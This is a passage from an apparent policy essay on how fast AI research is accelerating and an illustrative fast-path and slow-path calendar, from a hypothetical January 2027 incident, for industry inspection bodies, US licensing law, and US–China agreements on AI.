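People who expect less disruption mainly question what automated research would achieve. Fist and colleagues accept that automated research is advancing quickly, but are less sure how much it will accelerate AI's capabilities or create severe risks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz, and that already looks too low. Outside Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong signs of acceleration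 in three of four general measures by April.

If Anthropic's pace stayed constant, the company would make as much progress during two years of lawmaking as it used to make in about two and a half years at the low end of METR's range, or six at the high end. If its pace kept rising, it would make more.

### An illustrative calendar from January 2027

Past response times give a rough idea of when three kinds of control could take effect. The dates in the table depend on these assumptions:

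- A serious AI incident in January 2027 immediately persuades the companies, Congress, the President and China's government to act. A later incident would move every date back by the same amount.
- On the fast path, an industry body opens after nine months, as INPO did. On the slow path it takes three years, like the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Inspecting every member takes another three months, which is a guess based on the small number of companies.
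- Congress passes a licensing law in eight months, the median for the American laws of 1838, 1938, 1946, 1962 and 1990, or in 17 months, the longest of the five.
- A new licensing agency opens three months after the law, as in Japan in 2012, or five months after, as in the United States in 1947. Its standards take ten more months, as Japan's did.
- A US–China agreement without inspectors follows the Partial Test Ban Treaty (nine months to signature and two more to take effect) or the Convention on Nuclear Safety (eight years and 28 months).
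- An agreement with inspectors takes 52 months to negotiate, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco did, and a year to take effect. On the slow path it follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, at ten years and 20 months.

| Step | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body opens | October 2027 | January 2030 |
| Industry body has inspected every member | January 2028 | April 2030 |
| US licensing law signed | September 2027 | June 2028 |
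| Licensing agency opens | December 2027 | November 2028 |
| Licensing standards take effect | October 2028 | September 2029 |
| US–China agreement without inspectors takes effect | December 2027 | May 2037 |
| US–China agreement with inspectors takes effect | May 2032 | September 2038 |

Even the slow dates may be optimistic, because they come from efforts that eventually succeeded. On the fast path, the United States would have working safety-first rules in less than two years. That would still be seven months after OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher, and it would be too late if Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right. An agreement with inspectors would come years after either date.

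Congress could shorten the wait by including a rule that needs no new agency. The 1938 requirement to file safety evidence for new drugs took effect the day the President signed it. A fixed waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one could start just as quickly, although someone would still have to check that companies obeyed it. A cap on research computing might also slow AI progress. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15 per cent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration by a year. A cap that began when the law was signed in September would have to last 13 months to cover the period before licensing standards took effect. The delay might also be shorter than they estimate, because AI would be doing more of the research by then.

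Without a serious incident, Trump would probably veto a licensing law, so Congress might have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029. At the fast pace, licensing standards would then take effect in October 2030. Wiblin wants California to adopt much stronger rules immediately to cover the gap until Congress acts.
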